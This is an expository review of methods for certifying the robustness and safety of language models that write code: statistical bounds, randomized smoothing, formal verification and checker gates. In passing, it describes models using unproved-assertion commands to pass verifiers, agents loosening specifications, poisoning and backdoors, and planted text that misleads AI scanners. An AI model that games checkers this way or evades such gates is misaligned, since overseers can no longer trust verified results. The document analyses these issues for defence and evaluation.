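Much of the work in such a test goes into defining the distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) presents a small programming language for this. The tester describes possible situations as a graph whose nodes are, for example, questions or weather conditions, and whose edges connect things that can occur together. A Lumos program picks a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt, runs the model and has a separate checker judge the answer. After a set number of runs, it calculates the limits. The trials are independent and identically distributed only if the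 checker and other outside tools keep no memory of earlier runs and do not change between them.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. The table gives 95% confidence limits on the share of correct answers, with a stated sample of 200 scenes each.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
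|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the way? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the way? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Rain almost always led Qwen2-VL to give the wrong answer about right turns. But the correct answer was "yes" in every scene, so a model that always said "yes" would have received an excellent certificate. The exact sample size is also uncertain, because the paper reports that Qwen2-VL answered 83.2% of the right-turn questions correctly in clear weather, which is impossible with exactly 200 answers.

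A second test measured how often Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) and Qwen3 (four billion) reveal a private email address when a hostile text precedes the request. For each of 50 random prompts, an additional tool calculated lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model would keep the address private, taking into account every answer the model could give. Averaged over ten such tests, the bounds were 39% and 90% for Llama and 52% and 76% for Qwen. Qwen's chance of revealing an address was therefore at least 24%. With only one answer drawn per prompt at the default settings, the bounds for both models were 94% and 99%.

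Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this gap to the default settings, which do not reflect all the answers a model could give. A certificate therefore holds for one way of choosing tokens, and a user who changes the settings needs a new certificate. The 24% figure comes from ten limits, each with 95% confidence, so the confidence that all ten are right could be as low as 50%.

None of these tests involved code. A Lumos program for a code generator could combine a random task, library and wording, and use unit tests as the checker. The result would apply to ordinary use only if the graph produced each kind of request about as often as programmers make it.

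### Failures too rare to sample

A test without failures always gives a lower limit of zero on the failure rate, since a perfect model would have produced the same result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to raise that limit for a single fixed prompt. Like LLMChecker in the last section, the method explores a tree of possible continuations, but it uses the model's internal states to judge which unfinished answers look most like harmful ones and extends those first.

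When an unfinished answer is already harmful, the method adds the exact probability of generating it to a running total and stops exploring that branch. Because the branches do not overlap, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, whichever branches the search explores. This bound is certain, so it needs no confidence level.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous or illegal information, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. For Microsoft's Phi-4, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, which put the probability of one between zero and about 26%. The range is wide because 1,000 tokens allowed only about a dozen answers. The new method raised the lower limit to as much as 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a similar request to Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, ordinary sampling gave a range from zero to about 5%, and the new lower limit reached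 6 × 10⁻⁷.

A lower limit above zero proves that the model can fail, and the search shows the developer how, but the limit does not show that the model is safe. For Phi-4, the lower and upper limits still differ by a factor of almost ten trillion. The tests also defined harm crudely, counting an answer as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms.

The method also requires that a harmful beginning stay harmful whatever follows. A program that has already called a forbidden function meets this condition, but one that has not yet checked its input does not, because the model may add the check a few lines later.

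*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead uses a set of calibration examples to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on risk. While the model writes, a second model called a guardrail rates each completed statement, and the system goes back and tries again if the rating is too low. The limit applies to the risk that remains, as measured by the guardrail's own rating, so anything the guardrail overlooks counts as safe. The limit also holds only if new requests resemble the calibration examples, and an attacker can choose requests that don't.

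### Random changes chosen by the defender

Randomized smoothing defends against attacks by adding random changes to every input, including those an attacker chooses. The defender sets the distribution of these changes.

For an image classifier f, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and runs f on all of them. The most common label wins. This vote is in effect a new classifier, g. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the collection of noisy copies shifts only slightly, so most of the copies could have come from either image and the vote cannot change much. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give the standard result, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, the vote cannot change within a distance of

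R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 1.16. The defender does not know p exactly but can get a lower limit for it with the Clopper-Pearson method.

The formula depends only on p, so it applies to any classifier without modification (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). This lets smoothing scale to much larger problems than deterministic verification. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 survey by Li, Xie and Li, reports that smoothing worked for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, while verification methods that reach a definite answer in every case had reached only the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

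The guarantee applies to the vote g and not to the original classifier f, so the defender has to run the vote every time. Seferis and colleagues also report that certification usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of runs per input, though their analysis suggests that 100 to 1,000 times fewer would be enough, with little loss.

Slight noise can't be added to a word, so methods for text change whole words. *CluCERT* (2025), for instance, masks random words in a sentence and replaces them with similar ones. Doing this to arbitrary tokens in a program would usually break it, but a program still runs if a variable is renamed everywhere it occurs.

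### A vote on renamed programs

*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses such a vote to find mistakes but does not derive a guarantee. Its tool, CodeDenoise, creates versions of a program by giving random new names to some of its identifiers, and has a classifier label each version. If the most common label differs from the original program's label, the tool treats the original label as wrong. It then replaces the names that most influenced the classifier with names that another model predicts from the context. Across 18 classifiers, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of the wrong labels and raised accuracy by 2.04% on average.

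In March 2026, Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*, added a guarantee. They call their method, ENBECOME, the first to establish certified robustness for code models. It works with classifiers, such as models that label a program as defective or not, and needs only their answers:

1. Pick 90% of the program's identifiers at random.
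2. Insert, replace or delete random characters in each of them, in the same way wherever the name occurs.
3. Repeat this to get 100 versions of the program.
4. Run the classifier on every version and return the most common label.
5. Calculate the certified radius, which is the number of identifiers an attacker could change without changing the winning label.

### The two theorems

Let x be the original program, with h identifiers, and x′ the attacker's version, which changes at most r of them. Each random version of a program leaves k identifiers unchanged. Let g(x, y) be the probability that the classifier assigns the label y to a random version of x. Sampling gives a lower bound L and an upper bound U for this probability.

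Theorem 1 limits how far the attacker can lower the probability of the label:

g(x, y) − g(x′, y) ≤ β · U, where β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k identifiers from h, so β is the chance that at least one identifier left unchanged by the random masking is among the r that the attacker altered. If there is no such identifier, the proof assumes that the masking has hidden all of the attacker's alterations. The random versions of x and x′ are then identical, so the classifier gives the same output for both.

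Theorem 2 turns this into a certificate. If

L − β · U > 0.5,

then the vote on x′ still returns y, with a confidence of at least 1 − α. Han and colleagues set α to 0.001, which gives 99.9% confidence.

Suppose a program has seven identifiers, each random version leaves one of them unchanged, and all 100 versions get the label "defective". The lower limit is L = 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933, and U is practically 1. Since k = 1, β is r/7.

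| Identifiers altered (r) | Largest possible loss (β) | Remaining probability (L − β) | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 0.790 | Yes |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.648 | Yes |
| 3 | 3/7 | 0.505 | Yes |
| 4 | 4/7 | 0.362 | No |

The certified radius is therefore 3. More samples would not help, because even with L = 1, altering four identifiers would leave only 3/7, or 0.43. By this calculation, the radius is always less than half the number of identifiers, so no such certificate covers an attacker who renames most of the variables.

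### What ENBECOME achieved

Han and colleagues tested the method mainly with CodeBERT on defect detection and clone detection, which is deciding whether two pieces of code do the same job. They used MHM and ALERT, the renaming attacks described earlier, and CODA, which also changes the code's structure. They compared the method with RoPGen and SPACE, two defences that require further training of the model. The table shows the attack success rates.

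| Task and attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, MHM | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| Defects, ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
| Defects, CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Clones, MHM | 8.71% | 2.19% | 5.76% | 0.95% |
| Clones, ALERT | 17.73% | 3.92% | 10.64% | 1.36% |
| Clones, CODA | 38.10% | 10.51% | 21.03% | 1.68% |

ENBECOME lowered the attacks' average success rate in defect detection from 42.43% to 9.74%. It did better than the other two defences against every attack. The paper understates ENBECOME's lead over RoPGen in clone detection, because it gives RoPGen's average as 3.52%, while the three figures in the table average 5.54%.

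Accuracy hardly changed. In defect detection it rose from 61.86% to 62.15%, which the abstract mistakenly describes as a drop. Preparation took about 22 minutes, compared with 39 hours of training for RoPGen, but each program then needed 0.7 seconds instead of about 0.01. Increasing the number of versions from 100 to 1,000 did not clearly improve robustness against the attacks.

The method also helped with other models, though less with the two largest. ALERT's success rate fell from 86.54% to 30.04% against StarCoder and from 68.74% to 28.65% against Code Llama. Before the defence was applied, these two models were only 50% and 48% accurate at detecting defects, about what guessing would achieve if the two labels were equally common. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would work with a model that detects defects well.

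Han and colleagues also tried ENBECOME on models with a backdoor. The attack's success rate fell from over 96% to 9.30% in clone detection, but only from 91.55% to 42.31% in defect detection.

All three renaming and structural attacks are older than this defence. An attacker who knows about the vote could look for names that still mislead the classifier after random edits. A valid certificate would protect against such an attacker within its radius. The reported radius averages 1.63 identifiers in defect detection, where programs have 6.55 on average, and 2.39 in clone detection, where they have 8.20.

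### Where the proof and the procedure part

The proof requires the randomization to hide the altered identifiers. If an attacker renames `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, as in one of the paper's examples, the random versions of the two programs can be identical only if both names are hidden. ENBECOME only edits some of the characters in names, and these two names are still easy to tell apart with a few wrong letters in each. The classifier can respond to the difference, so the central step of Theorem 1 does not follow.

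Han and colleagues correctly note that inserting, replacing and deleting characters can turn any name into any other. However, the proof would require both names to produce the same edited names equally often, which almost never happens with only a few random edits.

The paper also uses one symbol for both the identifiers that the method randomly chooses to change (in the description of the sampling) and those it randomly chooses to keep (in the proof). Only the second meaning gives the radius of 3 in the worked case. With the first, k would be 6 and β would be 6/7 for a single altered identifier. The remaining probability would be 0.08, so there would be no certificate.

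Theorem 1 has a second error, so masking the names would not be enough to repair the proof. The derivation multiplies the probability that the classifier gives the right label by the probability that an altered identifier stays visible, which assumes that the two events are independent. They may not be, because an attacker can choose which identifiers to alter.

For example, suppose a classifier sees only one of seven names at a time and gives the right label for five of them. With enough samples, L and U are both close to 5/7. For two altered identifiers, the paper's formula gives 5/7 − (2/7 × 5/7) = 0.51, so it certifies a radius of 2. But if the attacker alters two of those five names, the classifier may give the right label for only three of the seven, and the vote changes.

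A safe formula subtracts β instead of β · U. In this example it gives 5/7 − 2/7 = 0.43 and correctly yields no certificate. It also avoids the need for U, which the printed formula slightly underestimates. In the worked case with 100 matching votes, U is practically 1, so the radius is still 3.

With the safe formula, the guarantee would hold for a version of ENBECOME that replaces each selected name with a placeholder unrelated to the original. It would cover changes to at most r identifiers, but not structural changes like CODA's. Someone would have to measure the votes again, because a classifier given one real name and six placeholders may be less consistent than one given six misspelt names. Until then, the average radius of 1.63 is not a proved limit for the system Han and colleagues tested. The measured fall in attack success does not depend on the proof.

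### A stable label can be wrong

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a correct certificate only gives a distance within which the label cannot change. The certificate does not show that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input.

ENBECOME's algorithm avoids this problem in tests by comparing the vote with the true label and giving no radius if they differ. This comparison is impossible in real use, where the true label is unknown.

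In the earlier example of a contributor who renames variables to get a vulnerable program past a project's detector, suppose the vote labels the program "safe" with a valid radius of 3. If the contributor changed at most three names, the original program would have received the same label, so the renaming did not cause the mistake. The program is still vulnerable, however, and with a detector that is right 62% of the time, ordinary mistakes may be a bigger problem than attacks.

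Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to decide where to search, and recommend showing the certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Why programs cannot be counted like labels

Smoothing requires one answer to receive clearly more votes than the others, which is easy to get with two labels. If a code generator receives 100 random variations of a request, it may write 100 different programs, most of them correct, so that no program gets more than one vote. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Seferis and colleagues conclude that treating every distinct answer as its own class makes smoothing "essentially useless".

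*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with poisoned training data, explains that when voting is used to certify one token at a time, each certificate assumes that all the earlier tokens stay the same. An attacker who can change one token therefore invalidates the certificates for the tokens after it. The paper instead certifies that the attacker cannot force a particular harmful output. For a code generator, this might mean that poisoned data could not make the model choose the insecure encryption mode ECB, even if the rest of the program changed.

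Seferis and colleagues instead have another model sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless, or answers that mean the same thing. The groups then serve as labels. If the sorting model makes mistakes at a rate ε below one half, and q is the lower limit on the share of answers it puts in the winning group, the lower limit on the true share is

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.875. When q is above one half, the result is never lower than q, so the paper concludes that q is a safe lower limit even if ε is unknown. The paper covers changes to images in models that read both images and text, and leaves changes to words and characters for future work.

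The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, but vulnerability detection tools often miss far more vulnerabilities than they falsely report. Suppose that 70% of a model's programs are vulnerable, and a tool like Bandit flags 21.4% of those, with no false alarms. The tool would then classify 85% of the programs as secure. The true share is 30%, so 85% would be far too high as a lower limit on the share of secure programs.

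Grouping programs by what they do would in practice mean comparing their results on a set of tests. A secure program and an insecure one could end up in the same group, like the two database queries described earlier. The certificate would then show that this group keeps winning, but the program the user receives could still change from secure to insecure.

A majority is also too low a standard for security. If 51 of 100 programs are secure, "secure" wins the vote, but the user runs only one program and has almost an even chance of getting an insecure one. The safe version of Theorem 1 could guarantee a minimum share of secure programs instead of just the winner of the vote. But even if every program for the original prompt were secure, altering one of seven identifiers could lower the guaranteed share to 6/7, or about 86%.

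## Proofs about the generated program and the whole workflow

A developer who cannot prove anything about a code generator can still check every program it writes. The generator produces a program, a separate checker compares it with a specification, and only a program that passes enters the project. This works even with a fragile or poisoned generator if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that violates the specification.

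A specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the result it must return. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar verifier for Rust programs. Both turn the program and its specification into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. In Lean, a person or a model writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

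Solvers need help with loops because they can't try every possible number of repetitions. Whoever writes the program has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each repetition. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The postcondition is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2, and the invariant is that the sum after i steps equals i(i + 1)/2. The loop ends when i reaches n, and at that point the invariant and the postcondition are the same formula.

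### A verified sorting function that loses the list

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

The second line requires that no number in the result r is larger than a number after it. It doesn't mention the input list a, so a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the verifier correctly accepts it.

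The developer could try to repair the specification step by step. The table shows what each version still allows for the input [3, 1, 3], whose correct result is [1, 3, 3].

| What the specification requires | A wrong result it allows |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | [ ] |
| In order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and with the same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
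| In order, with each value as often as in the input | None |

Only the last version describes sorting, and even that one doesn't limit the program's running time. A careful reader would notice the missing condition in a two-line specification, but specifications for harder problems are longer. In the largest benchmark described below, the median length is 26 lines and the maximum is 220.

### What models could prove in 2026

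*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 programming competition problems, each with a specification, a Rust program and a Verus proof. Experts wrote the first 91 by hand, and a coding agent produced the rest under human review. Ten models each had one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 did best overall. It wrote a correct program from the description for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2%, and a proof for a given program and specification for 13.8%. It managed all three together for only 6.8%.

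Much of the difficulty with proofs came from allowing only one attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated a slightly earlier version of the whole benchmark into Lean and let agents retry with Lean's error messages. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

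That result depends on the translation as well as on the proofs. Software translated 768 of the specifications into Lean, and agents translated the other 239. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the translations. For the remaining 349, the researchers relied mostly on reviews by an agent, which covered some of them only by sampling and found no mistakes. Without the translation, Opus 5.5 found a valid Verus proof within ten attempts for 49 of the 50 problems with the longest published Verus proofs, although it may have seen those proofs in training.

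Progress on other benchmarks has been similarly rapid. On DafnyBench, where a model has to restore missing hints to finished programs, the best score in the original study was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model in a later test, and Breen and colleagues' system reached 92.7%. In February, *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models coped best with Dafny and that Lean was still a significant barrier. By October, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues had proved or refuted all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026).

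The same system did much worse on new statements about translated Rust programs. In these programs, fixed-width numbers can overflow and a read can go past the end of a list, so a proof has to rule out each such failure. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. Another AI agent wrote the statements, and nobody knows how many of the 943 unresolved ones are true. Whole projects are also harder than single functions. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 projects with several modules each, the best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent.

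| Study | Task | Who wrote the specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Specification, program and proof, one attempt | The model | 6.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Proof only, one attempt | Experts, and an agent under review | 13.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Proof only, with retries | The same, restated for Lean | 100% |
| Breen and colleagues | Program and proof, up to 20 attempts | The researchers, checked partly by a model | 56.4% |
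| Ganguly and colleagues | Proof only, 30 minutes | Another AI agent | 52.7% |

The model achieved the perfect score on a task in which it received both the program and a reviewed specification. Serbanuta and colleagues leave open how well their results apply to their customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

### Verified programs that still fail

A high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny programs that software then translates into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether it returns the right answer. The likely cause is the prompt,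 whose example listed expected results as tests to run later instead of as conditions to prove.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Some failures may be due to the translation or the tests, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also had a specification that passed the researchers' check against the benchmark.

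Human review doesn't remove the problem. Xie and colleagues turned most of their reviewed postconditions into small programs and ran them on deliberately wrong answers. Sixty postconditions accepted at least one wrong answer. One task is to find the first and last position of a number in a list, or return −1 twice if the number is missing, and its postcondition accepted −9 and −8. The opposite mistake also occurs. Ganguly and colleagues report results on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 tasks, where a system from the company Harmonic proved 160 of the statements and refuted 23. At least those 23 statements were therefore false as written.

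The proofs also don't cover running time. Breen and colleagues ran their verified solutions to 127 easy and medium competition problems on the original tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Slow translation from Dafny to Python explains part of this, but the agents also chose programs that were easy to prove correct and slow to run. *P³* (2026) reports the same tendency on other benchmarks, including programs whose running time grows exponentially.

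### Specifications that change with the wording

If a model writes the specification as well as the program, small changes to the request can affect both. A reworded request may lead the model to omit a condition from the specification, and the verifier will then no longer reject programs for violating it.

FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java programs, tests how well models write specifications for existing code. Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, cites it as evidence of "substantial instability" when code is rewritten without changing its behaviour. The correct specification stays the same after such a rewrite, so any drop in accuracy is the model's mistake. FormalBench varies only the code, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording an English request. That effect may be similar, since rewording can change the generated programs considerably.

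One defence is to check the formal specification against both the program and a description in English. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) runs six checks between these three components. In one, Dafny checks that the program meets the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 tries to rebuild one component from another, and the system compares the result with the original. For instance, GPT-4 writes a new program from the specification alone. In the sorting example, this new program would probably not return an empty list, and the difference would reveal that the specification is too weak.

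Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four altered versions of each. Some versions had a weakened specification, and others had a changed description or program. All 240 altered versions still passed Dafny's own check, but Clover rejected every one. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it ran each check once, and 52 when each check needed to succeed in only one of ten runs. Clover also found six faulty examples among 33 that people had translated into Dafny.

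These were short programs with exactly one right answer for each input, and the comparison of two programs used only five test inputs. Clover also depends on a correct English description. If an attacker has changed the description, or if GPT-4 misreads it in the same way every time, all three components may agree on the wrong behaviour.

### The workflow as a chain of probabilities

The methods so far check one program at a time. GenOS, which Priami published in August 2026, is a theory of the whole workflow, from the request to the moment when a program enters the project (the commit). It treats each stage as a probabilistic map, meaning that every possible input to the stage has a probability for each possible output. The first stage turns a prompt p into a contract s, which is a specification of the wanted program. The second turns the contract into a program c. The probability of getting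 a particular program from a prompt is then

P(c | p) = Σ P(s | p) · P(c | s), summed over all contracts s.

Further stages, such as checking and repair, extend the chain in the same way. The input has to include the model's version, its settings and any state kept from earlier calls, because otherwise the same prompt could have different output probabilities.

Two programs rarely have the same text, so Priami compares them by what an observer can see. Suppose one program returns a sorted copy of a list and another sorts the original list in place. They are equivalent to an observer who sees only the returned list, but not to one who also looks at the original list afterwards. A security auditor might record network connections as well. A guarantee for one observer also holds for any observer who sees less, but not necessarily for one who sees more.

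A stage is compatible if, for equivalent inputs, it produces each class of equivalent outputs with the same probability. The individual programs may differ completely as long as the total probability of each class is the same. Priami proves that if every stage is compatible, two prompts with the same probabilities for each class of contracts also have the same probability of any final result the observer can distinguish, including a commit. This defines robustness for a whole coding agent without counting every new text as a failure.

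### The safe-commit theorem

GenOS treats correctness separately from robustness. Under its safe-commit theorem, every committed program satisfies its contract if the checker is sound and only programs it has accepted can reach the project. This holds whatever the generator does and however the agent repairs rejected programs.

The proof has two steps. The workflow commits a program only after the checker accepts it, and because the checker is sound, every program it accepts satisfies the contract. The proof uses no assumptions about the generator. The theorem does not require the checker to be complete, so the workflow may reject correct programs.

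Tests and AI reviewers do not meet the second condition. For these, Priami allows a weaker guarantee. If the probability that the checker wrongly accepts a program is at most β, the probability of an unsafe commit is also at most β. But an estimate of β from ordinary programs may be far too low under attack. For example, the criminals described earlier planted text in their code to mislead AI security scanners.

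### The error budget

No language model is likely to be exactly compatible, so Priami also measures how far a stage falls short. The distance between two sets of probabilities α and β over the observer's classes is

d(α, β) = ½ Σ |α(class) − β(class)|.

The distance between two distributions is 0 if every class has the same probability in both and 1 if they have no class in common. The defect of a stage is the largest distance between its outputs for any two equivalent inputs. Priami proves that the final distance is at most the initial distance plus the defects of all the stages.

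Suppose two wordings of a request lead to different kinds of contract 5% of the time, so their distance is 0.05. The generator has a defect of 0.02, and the checking stage has a defect of 0.01. In the 95% of cases where the contracts match, the generated programs can differ by at most 0.02. In the other 5%, they can differ completely, so the distance after generation is at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Checking adds at most 0.01, for a total of 0.08. If the first wording leads to a commit 60% of the time, the second leads to one between 52% and 68% of the time.

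### What it costs to measure a defect

For a commercial model, a tester has to estimate the defects by sampling. Priami's sampling theorem gives a sufficient number of runs per input:

N ≥ m² / (2τ²) · ln(4mM / δ)

Here m is the number of output classes, τ is the permitted error in each distance, M is the number of input pairs, and δ is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than τ. With four classes, a permitted error of 0.05, ten pairs and 95% confidence, the first factor is 16 / 0.005 = 3,200 and the logarithm is about 8.07. The tester therefore needs about 25,800 runs per input, or roughly 517,000 for the 20 inputs. At ten cents per run, they would cost about $52,000 for a single stage. A sharper standard inequality would lower this to about 7,000 runs per input, which is still a lot for an agent that takes minutes per task.

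Even this would not be enough for the example above, because the tester cannot show that a defect is at most 0.01 if the estimate may be off by 0.05. With a permitted error of 0.01, Priami's formula gives about 646,000 runs per input.

The tester also measures less than the theorem requires. A defect is the largest distance for any two equivalent inputs, but the tester measures the distance for only ten pairs, and an attacker can use a different pair. The budget therefore holds with the stated confidence only if the tester has covered all equivalent inputs or can prove a limit for the rest.

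Priami also offers the budget as a certificate for replacing one model with another, but the theorem needs a correction for this use. Suppose the old model always writes a sorting program that returns a copy, and the new one always writes a program that sorts in place. Each model is perfectly consistent, so both have a defect of zero, and the certificate would give a difference of zero between them. The actual difference is 1 for anyone who checks whether the original list has changed. The certificate is valid for a change of prompt, but a change of model requires measuring the distance between the two models directly.

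### What the GenOS test covers

Priami illustrates the theory with six small sorting programs, including one that sorts in descending order and one that drops duplicates. The test ran each program on all 121 lists of up to four numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. An observer who saw only the returned list could distinguish four kinds of program, and one who also saw the input list after the run could distinguish five.

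Three equivalent prompts, two in English and one formal, each had a 60% chance of leading to a commit. A fourth prompt had a 5% chance of leading to a contract for sorting in place. This initial distance of 0.05 shrank to 0.0275 for the programs and to 0.005 for the checker's verdicts, well within the budget.

All of these probabilities were fixed in advance, without using a language model. Another 20,000 trials with random probabilities produced no violations of the two inequalities being checked. Because both inequalities are mathematically true, any violation would have meant an error in the software. Priami makes no claim about how robust any particular model is, but proposes a test on real models that would include near misses, such as a request to sort a list in place instead of returning a sorted copy. An observer that cannot distinguish between these two behaviours is too coarse for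 this purpose.

### A gate in front of the agent's actions

A coding agent runs commands long before it commits any code. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the same division of labour to single actions. The model may only propose an action, in a fixed format, and a small program decides whether to carry it out. The program uses proofs that Lean has checked and conditions that must hold before and after the action. One such condition might be that a file lies inside the project's folder.

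In a test with an isolated file system, this gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had injected, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The gate blocked none of the harmless deletions and similar actions, but it missed its target of blocking 95% of the unsafe ones. The log of missed attacks showed which conditions the rules lacked, so the cause was an incomplete specification, as in the sorting example, rather than a fault in the proofs.

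Koomullil's framework also has a budget for small changes, but it multiplies where GenOS adds. Each stage i has a margin mᵢ, the largest change in its input that cannot alter its decision, and a gain gᵢ, the factor by which it can magnify a change. The permitted change at the start is the smallest value of

mᵢ / (g₁ · g₂ · … · gᵢ₋₁)

over all the stages. If three stages each have a margin of 0.6 and the first two have gains of 2 and 3, the values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the pipeline tolerates a change of 0.1. The formula applies to changes in the lists of numbers that represent a text, which a stage can magnify. Lean has checked the proof for two stages but not yet for longer chains.

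The certificates depend on five kinds of assumption that no proof covers, such as a person's or model's judgement that two sentences mean the same thing. Koomullil's framework lists these assumptions, so a user can at least see which ones to question.

### Whether a checker makes a robust model unnecessary

The safe-commit theorem suggests that developers could stop worrying about the robustness of code generators. The argument runs as follows:

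1. The specification rules out every harm that matters.
2. The checker accepts only programs that meet the specification.
3. Nothing the model produces takes effect until the checker has accepted it.
4. Therefore, an attacker cannot cause harm by influencing what the model reads or what it learned in training.

This argument is strong for a single function when a trusted person wrote the specification. If a poisoned model generates code with insecure encryption, the checker will reject it as long as the specification requires a particular secure mode. The argument is weaker when a company applies it to everything a coding agent does.

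The first premise fails if the attacker can influence the specification. An agent that repairs a bug often has to work out the intended behaviour from the bug report, which may come from a stranger. If the report describes a looser access rule as the intended one, the agent may write that rule into the specification and then prove that its program follows it. Ganguly and colleagues freeze the statement before the proof begins, and Breen and colleagues reject any solution that removes a given condition. Both measures stop the agent from making its task easier, but neither helps if the original specification was wrong.

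Even a specification written in good faith usually leaves out much of security. Pre- and postconditions describe a single run, whereas secrecy requires comparing two. For example, proving that a program's running time does not reveal a password requires proving that two runs with different passwords take equally long. Defenders of the argument can reply that many security rules are the same for thousands of programs. A team could specify once that user text never becomes part of a database command, and apply that rule everywhere. This would exclude the insecure database query described earlier, however the prompt was worded. Such shared rules would not cover requirements specific to one business, such as who may approve a refund.

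The second premise is the best supported, but it also requires care. Dafny has commands that tell the verifier to accept a statement without proof, and a model may use them to pass verification. Breen and colleagues filter out these commands and use a second model to check for subtler tricks. The software that translates a verified program into Python or Rust also has to be correct, because the proof applies only to the Dafny program.

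Coding agents routinely violate the third premise because they run commands before there is a finished program to verify, and those commands can leak a password. A gate like Koomullil's would restore the premise for the actions it covers, but its rules need a complete specification of safe behaviour, and the rules that were tested let through a third of the unsafe actions.

Finally, an attacker can cause harm without getting a bad program accepted. Priami notes that even with a correct system, equivalent prompts may lead to very different rejection rates, running times and costs. If every attempt has at least a probability p of success, whatever happened before, the chance that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 50%, ten attempts all fail at most 0.1% of the time. If planted text lowers the chance of success to 5% per attempt, all ten fail about 60% of the time. The project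 stays safe, but the repair doesn't arrive and the company pays for the attempts. A team whose agent keeps getting stuck may also switch the checker off, as many programmers already do with approval requests.
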